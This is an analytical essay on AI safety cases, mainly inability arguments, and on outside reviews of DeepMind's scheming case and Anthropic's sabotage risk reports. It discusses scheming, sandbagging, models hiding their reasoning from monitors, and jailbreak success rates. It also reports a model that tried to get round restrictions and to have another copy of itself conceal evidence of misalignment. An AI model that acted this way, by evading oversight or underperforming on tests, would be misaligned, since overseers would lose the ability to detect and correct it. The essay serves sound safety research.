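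Leaving the argument unwritten also shifts the burden of proof, which a safety case places on the developer. If the developer publishes only scores and a conclusion, anyone who doubts the conclusion more or less has to show that the model is dangerous. That takes money, skilled testers and ideally a version of the model without safety training, which few outsiders can get.

This also matters politically, as Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* explains. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote it, expects evidence about powerful AI to be sparse and thinks companies will be able to avoid looking for evidence that would embarrass them. A great deal then depends on whether the public conclusion is that companies can't argue for safety, which sounds like a reason to pause, or that nobody has compelling evidence of risk, which sounds like a reason to go ahead. Greenblatt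 gives this as the case against his own position and agrees that the burden should be on developers.

The fourth problem is that nobody has stated when the conclusion would stop holding. Kelly wants every safety case to identify the expected lifetime of both the system and the argument. Without this information, the developer of the model that solved three exercises can keep calling it safe after somebody publishes much better hacking tools for it, and readers can't tell whether the original claim was meant to cover those tools.

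Barnett and Thiergart describe a premise that developers rely on between tests. Developers test at intervals and assume that a somewhat more capable model is still safe until the next test, because warning signs will appear well before dangerous abilities do. This gap is the "safety buffer". If it is smaller than expected, or if the warning signs and the danger arrive together, a model can become dangerous between two tests. Barnett and Thiergart write that Anthropic discussed the buffer explicitly in its first policy but depended on it only implicitly in a later version. If they are right, the later policy still needed the premise but no longer stated it, which made it harder for readers to challenge.

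### A precedent from aviation

The defenders reasonably reply that nobody writes down every premise and that competent outsiders can usually work out the missing ones. Their best example is DO-178C, the standard that software makers follow to get regulators' approval for software on commercial aeroplanes. It lists objectives, such as testing every statement in the program, but contains little explanation of why meeting them makes the software safe enough. C. Michael Holloway of NASA's Langley Research Center concluded that the standard's safety argument was implicit.

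It also seemed to be a good argument. When Holloway wrote *Making the Implicit Explicit*, companies had been using the previous version, DO-178B, for about two decades, and he reports that nobody had attributed a fatal commercial accident to a software error in that time. He also thought that the parts of a safety argument exist "implicitly in the collective minds" of the developers of any successful engineered system. A defender of capability reports would say almost exactly the same about an AI company's staff.

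Holloway set out to reconstruct the argument, with funding from NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). He soon found that the objectives did not map one-to-one onto claims, although he had first expected them to. The most critical class of software has 71 objectives. He judged that 21 were probably part of the main argument that the software is correct, 36 affected how confident anyone should be in that argument, and 14 only set the context. Testing every statement belongs to the second group, because a program can be correct even if the tests missed part of it.

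He also found a premise that readers could only infer. DO-178C assumes that software which correctly meets its requirements will not contribute to unsafe conditions, provided that other engineers have made those requirements safe. Holloway and Graydon (2018) published the full reconstruction in *Explicate '78*. So outsiders can recover an unwritten argument, including a very important premise.

The work took more than five years, however, from September 2012 to January 2018. A system card is much shorter than DO-178C and its companions, but an AI developer may replace the model within months. Holloway also had help that readers of a system card don't get. The standards bodies had by then published a short rationale for DO-178C, and a retired FAA chief scientist for software reviewed the work at several stages. Even so, Holloway and Graydon observe that warrants, the reasons why evidence supports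 a conclusion, are difficult to discern. Readers of AI reports most often have to invent these reasons too.

Reconstructions of the same document can also differ. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, had earlier turned DO-178B into a diagram of claims that closely followed its chapters. The top claim was that the considerations in DO-178B "are taken into account". Holloway wanted the underlying reasons instead. The teams had different aims, so their results don't contradict each other, but they show that a reader can extract a faithful argument from a document and still learn little about why anything is safe.

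Holloway's conclusion supports the critics. He writes that when the argument is implicit, it is hard to know why the standard has worked, and therefore hard to predict whether it will keep working. He wrote this before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which flight-control software pushed the aircraft's nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. The software broadly did what its requirements specified, but Holloway's condition that other engineers had made those requirements safe did not hold.

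A long, good record also made it reasonable to trust an unexplained standard, though that record may owe a lot to things other than the standard. Graydon and Holloway warn in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software "work". AI developers have a much shorter record, and it comes from models less capable than each new generation. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart similarly argue that nobody has a track record of forecasting what future models will be able to do, and that there may be few generations left in which to build one before models become dangerous.

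The critics also find arguments in developers' documents. OpenAI and Apollo Research reported a training method that cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues call this an "implicit risk reduction argument" and suggest that the remaining scheming may fall under the residual risk that the developer accepts. They also say that developers' system cards and safety documents already contain implicit decisions about residual risk.

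This supports the defenders' claim that the reasoning exists, but reconstructing it settles little about whether it is sound. Readers can identify the missing premise in the scheming example, that a rate under 1% is low enough. Whether that premise is true depends on how often a released model would be in situations like the tested ones and how much harm it could do there. Feakins and colleagues want developers to document such decisions, partly so that outsiders can see that the developers took the relevant steps at the right time.

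### Would a written argument improve companies' thinking?

Greenblatt has a different doubt about safety cases. He thinks writing one would have "bad epistemic effects on researchers", meaning they would think less clearly about risk. They would be looking for reasons why a model is safe, under pressure to make the company look as good as possible. He also thinks the company very likely wouldn't stop if they found none.

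Greenblatt would have companies publish risk reports that compile all the significant evidence about catastrophic risk, including safety incidents, broken commitments, employees' views and cases where the evidence is too thin to rule a risk out. Outside experts with no financial ties to the company would review the work and comment on whether the report's redactions hide important evidence. He concedes that a company could still play down its problems, but its staff would at least be looking for the strongest arguments on both sides.

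By contrast, one expert quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* concluded that developers would need a variety of AI models whose flaws don't coincide. He says he wouldn't have been thinking about this if he hadn't been considering how to make a comprehensive safety case.

These are two people's impressions, and both could be right. A researcher sketching a hypothetical safety case loses nothing by finding a gap in it. Employees who find one just before a planned release may cost their company a lot of money, so the exercise is more likely to go wrong where it matters most. Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is describing "paper safety", the engineers' term for safety cases that rubber-stamp a decision. Their remedy is to collect evidence about risks throughout development. This would help with timing but wouldn't remove the commercial pressure.

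Greenblatt's proposal conflicts with Kelly's remark about unexplained evidence. He says a risk report need not make specific claims about the level of risk, because people disagree so much about powerful AI that a company's evidence is more useful than its interpretation. That makes sense when the question is whether future systems will scheme, since specialists start from very different assumptions. It is less persuasive for hacking exercises, where readers mainly lack the score that the developer would have treated as dangerous and the developer's reason for choosing it. They can't work out either from more data.

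He is open to a compromise in which developers try to write a safety case and include it in the risk report, where others can criticise it. He also wants them to say openly when they can no longer argue compellingly for a high degree of safety. That would deal with much of the burden-of-proof problem if companies actually did it.

### What remains in dispute

Almost everyone in this debate, including Goemans and colleagues, wants developers to publish more of their reasoning or evidence, and Buhl and colleagues want governments to encourage this. Barnett and Thiergart also agree with the defenders that developers tacitly rely on an inability argument. The defenders consider it a reasonable argument that needs to be written down, while Barnett and Thiergart see it as a set of unreviewed assumptions, some of which nobody can currently justify.

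They also disagree about what should happen if the written argument turns out to be bad. Buhl and colleagues want developers to commit to using safety cases in deployment decisions. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to stop development. Greenblatt doubts that a badly made safety case would provoke strong action, and he wants campaigners to wait for high risk, or compelling evidence of it, before protesting loudly. If he is right, outsiders could refute the published premises without changing what the company does. They would still know more about the risk, but their criticism would be much less useful if the company did not have to respond.

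Khlaaf and West would object even to a complete and honest document, because the company would still have chosen its own limit. Feakins and colleagues would ask for evidence from earlier in development. Publishing an inability argument would therefore meet Barnett and Thiergart's demand for declared assumptions, and possibly their demand for justification, but it would not satisfy Khlaaf and West or Feakins and colleagues.

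### What the law requires

Feakins and colleagues point out that developers in other industries can derive their safety requirements from obligations in laws and standards, whereas frontier AI has no such established body of rules. Operators of offshore oil and gas installations in Britain, for example, have had to produce safety cases under regulations from 1992. AI law has begun to require some written reasoning, but the duties differ a good deal from place to place.

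The European Union goes furthest. Its AI Act imposes duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out one way to meet them. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter promises to send the EU's AI Office a model report before it puts such a model on the market. The company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including its safety margins, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. These two requirements address the first and last of the four drawbacks almost exactly.

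But signatories to the Code send their model reports to the regulator. They publish at most a summary, and only as far as publication is needed to assess or reduce the risks. Signing is voluntary, although a company that doesn't sign still has to show that it complies with the Act. If signatories keep their promises, a written argument should exist for each of these models, and the AI Office can examine it. A reader of the public system card is then in much the same position as a reader of Anthropic's 2024 summaries, and has to work out an argument that the company has already written down for someone else.

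American state law requires less. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, large developers must publish a safety framework covering how they set and assess capability thresholds. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, but they do not have to explain why the results show that the model is acceptably safe. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is broadly similar, requiring published frameworks and incident reports.

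*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a stronger duty. Institutions would have to substantiate their claims and provide an effective way to challenge and correct them, and completing a documentation checklist would not be enough. The paper recommends independent assessment when the consequences are severe, people contest the assumptions, or an institution's incentives threaten credible review. Frontier AI releases plausibly meet all three conditions.

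SB 53 may give developers a reason to stay vague. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. If a developer writes that "a model which fails these exercises cannot attack a real network", somebody could show that the statement is false. The developer takes less legal risk by publishing the score and leaving readers to draw that conclusion. The good-faith exception should protect honest premises, but a cautious lawyer might still advise leaving them out.

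## What happened when inability arguments were written out and checked by outsiders?

A few developers have published many of their premises, and outsiders have examined them one at a time. The clearest example is Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which Mary Phuong and colleagues published in May 2025. Outside reviewers reported on it in April 2026 in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. METR has reviewed three arguments by Anthropic, with much more help from the developer than DeepMind's reviewers had.

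### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

DeepMind's top claim is that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm in its deployment even if it were misaligned, meaning that it had goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argues that a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances that it can act on. It then argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, because the model did poorly on practice tasks that required it to act covertly or to notice and use facts about its own situation.

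To set the level of stealth a model would need, DeepMind assumes that ordinary workplace supervision has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their companies. It infers that an AI system under similar supervision would have to be as stealthy as those people. An ordinary system card would probably omit this premise, and a reader told only that the model scored badly on stealth tests would be unlikely to guess that DeepMind's threshold depends on how well companies supervise their staff.

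The premise also makes this an odd inability argument. Clymer and colleagues require a model to be harmless with no restrictions on it, but DeepMind argues that the model is harmless as long as somebody supervises it. The reviewers noticed on their first reading that this might be a control argument, and later listed it among the points they could have developed with more time.

The reviewers found DeepMind's tests thoughtful, commended the company for releasing them openly, and approved of an inability claim because it avoids the harder problem of proving that a model's goals are good. They also credited DeepMind with naming some of the defeaters of its own case, and it had already raised ten of the twenty on their list.

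### How the reviewers worked

Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in total. The group knew about safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. They used Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby that requires a safety case to leave no credible doubt that could change its conclusion. Bloomfield is also an author of the review, so its favourable opinion of the method is not independent.

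Each reviewer first read DeepMind's paper alone and wrote down any doubts, so that they would not all focus on the same ones. They then checked the scope and logic of the case, wrote their own description of the system, looked for counterexamples and assessed the test results. They also sketched three counter-cases, which are arguments that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion. Throughout, they tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to offset the bias of people who write safety cases for their own products.

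The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind. The company explained what it meant by the top claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end, but the published review does not include a reply from DeepMind. The reviewers therefore had to supply several missing pieces themselves. They write that with closer contact, they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information.

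### What the reviewers found

The reviewers could not tell what DeepMind was claiming to prevent, because its paper does not define "severe harm". In its wider research plan, DeepMind describes severe harms as ones that significantly harm humanity and leaves it to society to decide where they begin. The reviewers replied that until society agrees on a limit, the company has to say what its own argument covers. To continue, they set their own limit of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident.

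They also could not tell what system DeepMind was describing. It might have been the bare model, or the model with its scaffolding, memory, tools and monitors. The setting was "internal deployment", but DeepMind did not specify whether this meant its own staff or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Search and Gmail. These gaps matter to the argument because a model that could not work out its circumstances unaided might learn them from its instructions or from files that employees had left where it could read them.

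DeepMind set a time limit on its argument, which few system cards do. The argument covered the model's immediate successors for four months. The reviewers found this limit too informal because DeepMind did not tie it to any measurable change in the model and was meanwhile working to improve planning and other skills that help with scheming. The limit had passed about seven months before the review appeared.

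The most serious objection is to the comparison with employees. DeepMind's argument relies partly on the claim that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, so the reviewers looked for people who had. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, one bad change got through the ordinary checks on a system with a lot of power, and nobody needed to be stealthy.

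Knight Capital is a weaker example than the reviewers suggest, because its losses were less than half of their own $1 billion limit. Knight Capital and the CrowdStrike outage were also both accidents, while DeepMind's paper is mostly about deliberate, covert harm. But if a careless engineer can crash millions of computers with one update, a malicious engineer can presumably send the same update on purpose and pass it off as a mistake. DeepMind's top claim is also not restricted to scheming. The reviewers took the broad wording to be intentional, on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not a model was scheming. The CrowdStrike outage is a fair counterexample to that assumption.

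DeepMind's evidence for the premise was also thin. Its diagram of the argument cites "threat modelling and examples" to support the claim about employees, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph drawing the analogy. DeepMind cited expert consensus for the claim that severe harm requires basic situational awareness. The reviewers read the sources and concluded that they show situational awareness matters for safety and comes in degrees, but not that the basic level is the minimum for severe harm.

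The structure of the argument also fails if a model can be dangerous with only one of the two abilities. The reviewers say a stealthy model with no situational awareness could be dangerous if its users had told it everything it needed to know. A model with situational awareness but no stealth might persuade staff to relax their supervision. The reviewers therefore recommended that DeepMind show that the model lacks both abilities, which is considerably harder than showing that it lacks one.

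For each claim, they asked whether the test results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter in real use. They reached the same two verdicts on situational awareness. The tests were narrow and partly overlapping, and mostly examined the model without the tools and memory it might have in use.

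To take invented numbers, suppose a model without the dangerous ability fails such tests 95% of the time, and a model that would have the ability once it had its tools fails them 60% of the time. A failure is then only about 1.6 times as likely from the first model as from the second, so it is weak evidence of inability. The reviewers declined to give numbers because people would disagree too much about them. The two who weighed the evidence found the exercise useful but its result less so.

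The reviewers conclude that DeepMind had not justified its claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro to the standard they would expect for a system that could do so much damage. They do not claim that the model was dangerous, and they attribute the gaps to the state of the field without singling out DeepMind.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

Anthropic published its first report of this kind, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in October 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe it as practice for obligations that the company's policy might later impose. It assesses the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1, acting on misaligned goals, would contribute to a later catastrophe. Two of its three general claims are about inability. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, and that it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks while doing them.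 The third claim, that the model was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals, is about trustworthiness.

METR saw the full text, asked for unpublished evidence and sent its objections to Anthropic before publishing. It rated each objection as minor, significant if it cast real doubt on a claim but did not affect the report's conclusion, or critical if it would lead METR to reject the conclusion. None of the three reviews contains a critical objection.

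| Anthropic's argument | METR's review | Objections METR dropped | METR's view of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, Opus 4 and 4.1 | August to October 2025 | A net fall from 23 to 12 | Agrees |
| Sabotage report, Opus 4.6 | February to March 2026 | 8, after Anthropic revised the report | Agrees |
| Section on automated research, Opus 4.6 | March to May 2026 | 2, for revisions METR expected | Agrees, but not on the report's evidence |

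In the pilot, METR's questions led Anthropic to correct a mistaken belief about its own model. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read that text. Training that penalises a model for writing down bad intentions may teach it to leave them out without giving them up. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first answered that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The claim that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning depends partly on how much pressure was applied, so this is the best evidence in any of the reviews that outside questions improve an inability argument.

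METR still only mostly agreed with that claim. It thought a model might conceal a simple goal without reasoning about it in writing, and wanted Anthropic to specify how complex a task the claim covered. Anthropic had put the limit on Opus 4's reliable software work at tens of minutes, but METR considered it plausible that the model could reliably do hour-long tasks with very expensive scaffolding, such as taking a vote among 1,000 attempts. METR did not think this made the model dangerous, because the method would be impractical and a model that can do hour-long tasks is still far from being capable of sabotage.

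By February 2026 the inability claims were harder to defend. Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 claimed that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from the company's tests. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) marks METR's agreement with this claim as "Uncertain". METR at least mostly agreed with every other claim in the review. It expected the model to recognise artificial test scenarios, and it knew of misbehaviour, none of it severe, that the tests had missed.

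METR also objected that Anthropic gave very little evidence of an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do by itself. The tests of whether the model could disguise its reasoning did not use fine-tuning, which Clymer and colleagues treat as a premise of any inability argument. After Anthropic revised the report, METR dropped its objection about the lack of falsifiable claims on what abilities sabotage would take, but it still objected to the main evidence about autonomy, a survey of 16 Anthropic employees.

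METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible. It added that it was more confident in this because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

The survey came up again in METR's next review, which covered a section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on the danger of AI systems automating research. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of the company's AI researchers, that AI research was an early proxy for other fields, and that the risk in every field was therefore very low. The company relied mainly on the survey because the model was already reaching the top of most of Anthropic's tests.

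METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticises both steps. METR thought the proxy was probably good but wanted an explicit argument that dangerous automation would reach AI research before it reached fields such as biology. The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic would still have got the most reassuring result possible.

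Five of the 16 participants at first gave more worrying answers. Anthropic contacted them and afterwards reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But it told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR considered Anthropic's summary inaccurate and expected the company to correct it.

METR (2026) writes that if it had to rely only on the original report, it "would likely disagree" that the risk was very low. It agreed because of its own tests, and because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports that the model had automated any risky field of research. METR could have run its tests before the release, but a developer deciding whether to release a model has no record of its public use, so the developer's argument has to hold up without one.

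These reviews are less independent than they look. Under their agreement, METR needed Anthropic's approval to publish, and in 2026 Anthropic could veto a review altogether. METR reworded one minor point in the March review to protect confidential information and made no redactions in the May one. METR still published its unfavourable verdict in May, and Anthropic let it tell people throughout that a review was under way, so a veto would have been noticeable. METR wants to limit Anthropic's control to redactions in future.

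### METR's own argument about GPT-5

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 and drew the safety conclusion itself. According to its later summary, METR judged that further small improvements to similar models were unlikely to be dangerous, either by automating AI research or by letting a model copy itself and operate outside human control. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists the GPT-5 report among those produced in partnership with a developer.

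METR did identify the assumptions behind this conclusion, in an "assurance checklist" that it asked OpenAI to answer. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. METR also used an AI system to read GPT-5's reasoning, which helped it judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. But the public version of the GPT-5 report does not give the whole checklist. Lucas Sato, who worked on the report, wrote in an online comment that the redactions included details and specific wording of the checklist, and that none of them affected the conclusions.

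METR published the similar checklist it used for Anthropic's pilot, which has ten main assumptions. For instance, the developer confirms that it did nothing in training that would quietly reduce a dangerous ability, that it never saw the model deliberately underperforming at any stage, and that METR's access was good enough to match the best performance seen inside the company. Like the premises in the hacking template, these concern elicitation and sandbagging. Even an expert reader of a system card couldn't supply them, because only the developer knows whether they are true. METR published its questions to Anthropic but had to withhold the answers.

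The checklist was also useful beyond GPT-5, since Anthropic's mistaken statement about training pressure was an answer to one of its questions. It still depends on the developer's knowledge and honesty. METR tried to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had interviewed only one by the time it published.

METR reused the method for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and described the reasoning more fully. METR checks whether a model fits the historical trend, extends the trend forward, and then compares the predicted abilities with those a catastrophe would require. Many of its safeguards against underestimating the model rely on assurances from OpenAI, whose communications and legal staff also had to approve the text.

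OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes tried to get round restrictions, and had even tried to make another copy of itself conceal evidence of misalignment. Further training might remove this behaviour, or it might teach later models to avoid detection. By June 2026 METR thought that neither assurances nor ordinary outside testing before release could show which would happen, because finding out takes deep access to the developer's internal systems.

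### What a table of scores would have allowed

Outsiders could have made some of these objections from a list of results and a short description of the tests. They could have seen that DeepMind's tests were narrow, that it had compared the model with only a few people, and that it had not ruled out sandbagging. Stein-Perlman made similar objections to system cards that contained hardly any argument.

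The most fundamental objections were possible only because the premises had been written down. The CrowdStrike outage has no bearing on a model's score on a stealth test, and it became relevant only because DeepMind had stated that supervised people cannot cause severe harm. METR could object to the step from AI research to other fields because Anthropic had written that step down. The DeepMind reviewers could look for the missing threat modelling because a diagram had a box for it.

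Outsiders could not always find the problems from the published argument alone, though. METR learned the survey's answer options from private correspondence, and the problem with Opus 4's training came to light only through confidential questions. A careful reader of Anthropic's public reports would have found the weak proxy step. They would also have found the five employees who changed their minds, because the system card included their answers, but they would not have found the fault in the survey question.

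None of this shows how much difference the written argument made, because nobody gave DeepMind's scores to a second team without the argument and compared the objections. The DeepMind reviewers report that many of their findings were already among the doubts they wrote down on first reading, and that members with more experience of AI and safety work spotted more of them. Some of the results they attribute to their structured method may therefore be due to the people who used it. They were also looking for faults, and would probably have found many in any argument of this length.

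The effect on decisions is even less clear. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites DeepMind's safety case, but in its safety framework, published later, DeepMind calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. The reviewers could not tell whether the case had influenced the release or was only research. They judged it by the standard for a release decision, which is too strict if DeepMind never meant it to support one. Opus 4.6 was already on the market when METR's reviews of it appeared, and by May Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, that the reviews did not cover. Anthropic changed its reports in response to METR, but none of the reviews led it to change its conclusion about a model.

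Anthropic published its next Risk Report in August 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, can request an external review of the report. The trust had not done so, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026).

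## Is inability the only argument developers can make?

A defender can admit that the inability arguments outsiders have reviewed contain gaps and still say that developers have no better argument. This could mean that inability is the only argument developers use, the only one that could be sound, or the only one easy enough to make for every release. One of these claims can be true while another is false, since a company might use an unsound argument because it is easy to make.

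### Why inability came first

In 2024, most models were weak enough that few people needed much convincing that they couldn't cause severe harm. AISI wrote that existing models lacked the abilities needed for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so arguments based on capability tests would be enough. It expected that much more capable models might need other kinds of argument. Clymer and colleagues also thought GPT-4 was far from being able to copy its own weights out of its developer's servers.

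An inability argument also spares the developer from having to prove that its model will behave well. Clymer and colleagues explain why this is hard. A model in use receives far more inputs than testers can try, so an input that triggers catastrophic misbehaviour may be too rare to appear in testing but still appear after release. A model with bad intentions might also behave well until it sees a good opportunity to misbehave. Neither problem matters if the model is too weak to do serious harm whatever it tries.

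Clymer and colleagues' control and trustworthiness arguments both assume that the model's weights are secure, because a thief could run the model without its restrictions or train the good behaviour out of it. Inability arguments don't need this assumption. For a company that publishes its weights, inability is therefore nearly the only argument available. It is also harder to make, because the model has to stay incapable however other people train it afterwards.

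### How the alternatives compare

Clymer and colleagues rate arguments in each family on practicality, maximum strength and scalability. An argument is strong on practicality if a leading AI company could put it into use within a year without fundamental research advances, and moderate if it needs steady progress of a familiar kind. Its maximum strength is strong if it could reduce the risk of catastrophe to an acceptable level by itself, and moderate if it would need support from other arguments. Scalability is about how powerful a system the argument could cover. It is weak if the argument fails before AI can automate half of the cognitive work, by economic value, in one of the ten largest economies, and strong if the argument would still work for systems that are collectively superhuman.

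| Argument | Practicality | Maximum strength | Scalability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | Moderate to strong | Strong | Weak |
| Control | Moderate to strong | Strong | Moderate to strong |
| Trustworthiness, by showing that the system isn't faking good behaviour | Varies considerably | Moderate | Moderate |
| Trustworthiness, by finding out what the system believes | Moderate | Varies considerably | Strong |
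| Deference to AI advisers | Moderate | Varies considerably | Strong |

Clymer and colleagues rate inability "strong" for practicality in a summary of capability tests, but they lower the rating when they explain it, because the tests' assumptions still need research.

By these ratings, inability was not the only argument that could be sound, since control scored at least as high on every scale. But the ratings are the judgements of four researchers in March 2024, and the maximum strength ratings are for well-made arguments, which may be far better than the ones developers produce.

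### When developers stopped claiming it

The AI Security Institute expected confidence in inability to fall as test scores approached the thresholds, and planned its research accordingly. For models of medium capability, it was working on safety cases that combined safeguards against misuse with claims about inability. For highly capable models, it expected that systems might sandbag the tests or try to subvert the safeguards.

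Developers began to reach the middle stage within a year.

| Date | Model | Danger | Developer's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Biological and similar weapons | Could not rule out the dangerous level, so released it with stronger protections |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | Biological and chemical weapons | Treated as High, as a precaution |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | Hacking | Treated as High, as a precaution |
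| 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), before release | Hacking | Could not rule out Critical |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Hacking | Meets the Critical threshold |
| 5 November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber (OpenAI) | Hacking | Critical, available only to vetted customers |

Developers abandon the inability argument separately for each danger and each capability threshold. For about seven months after July 2025, OpenAI relied on safeguards in biology while still treating its models as below High in hacking. It then moved from High to Critical in hacking after about another seven months.

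OpenAI built GPT-6 Cyber, the last model in the table, to find and exploit security flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, all of which Mozilla, its maker, classed as high severity. Since finding and exploiting flaws is the model's purpose, OpenAI would be unlikely to argue that the model is too weak to carry out attacks.

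The thresholds may change too. On 18 August, between OpenAI's two statements about Astra, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the policy that defines High and Critical. If the definitions change, a later claim that a model is below Critical may not mean what it did in September.

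### What "cannot rule out" means

For Astra, OpenAI used the same kind of reasoning in biology as in hacking, but with different results. A model is High in biology if it can meaningfully help novices create known threats. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests for this, each with an "indicative threshold" based on experts' scores. Safety training makes the model refuse some questions, so OpenAI also gives a cautious upper estimate that counts every refusal as correct.

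| Test | Threshold | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra is above the threshold on three of the four tests, but on the tacit knowledge test only if its refusals count as correct answers. OpenAI treats the model as High as a precaution, without concluding that it can help a novice make a weapon. It says studies of how much the model helps people in a real laboratory may change this classification.

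The thresholds also show what score on these tests would worry OpenAI, which was unclear from the o3 card in April 2025. On the protocol and tacit knowledge tests, OpenAI uses 54% and 80%, the scores that o3 fell short of. A reader who had assumed a stricter limit for o3 would have been wrong about OpenAI's rule, but may have been right about the danger.

An inability argument needs evidence that the model lacks a dangerous ability. A developer that "cannot rule out" the ability does not have enough evidence to show either that the model has it or that the model lacks it. The developer has the burden of proof in a safety case, so the inability argument fails even though nobody has shown that the model is dangerous.

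Adding protections when danger can't be ruled out is reasonable if they cost much less than the harm. If a catastrophe would cost twenty times as much as the protections, and the protections would prevent it, they are worth having once the probability of danger passes 5%. But then "cannot rule out" might describe a model with a 6% chance of being dangerous or one with a 90% chance, and readers can't tell which. The phrase may reflect weak tests as much as a strong model. OpenAI thinks two of its four High biology tests may have become saturated.

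OpenAI resolved the uncertainty about hacking in less than four weeks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) based the August statement on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical.

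Astra then scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. However, it seemed to remember some of the flaws, which makes the score weaker evidence of its ability. In one task it failed with the flaw it was given, recalled a different one from its training, and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer.

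Barnett and Thiergart object that tests can only set a lower limit on ability, but a lower limit was all OpenAI needed to show that Astra was dangerous. OpenAI still hasn't shown that a model is dangerous in biology, and 14 months after its first High rating it was still treating new models as High only as a precaution.

### What safeguards arguments still assume

OpenAI argues that its safeguards for Astra reduce the risk of severe harm enough to allow release. It says the safeguards have to cover both people misusing the model and the model taking harmful actions that nobody authorised. Against misuse, it relies on refusals, classifiers that look for harmful activity, later detection of abusers, and limits on who can use the most advanced hacking abilities.

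OpenAI's evidence includes tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for Sol. If refusals were the only protection and attempts were independent, an attacker making ten attempts against Astra would still have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. OpenAI's argument therefore also depends on its other protections and on claims about what attackers can't do.

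Clymer and colleagues give a formula for a similar situation, in which an AI system keeps attempting something catastrophic until it succeeds or the developer catches it. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds first is

P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)],

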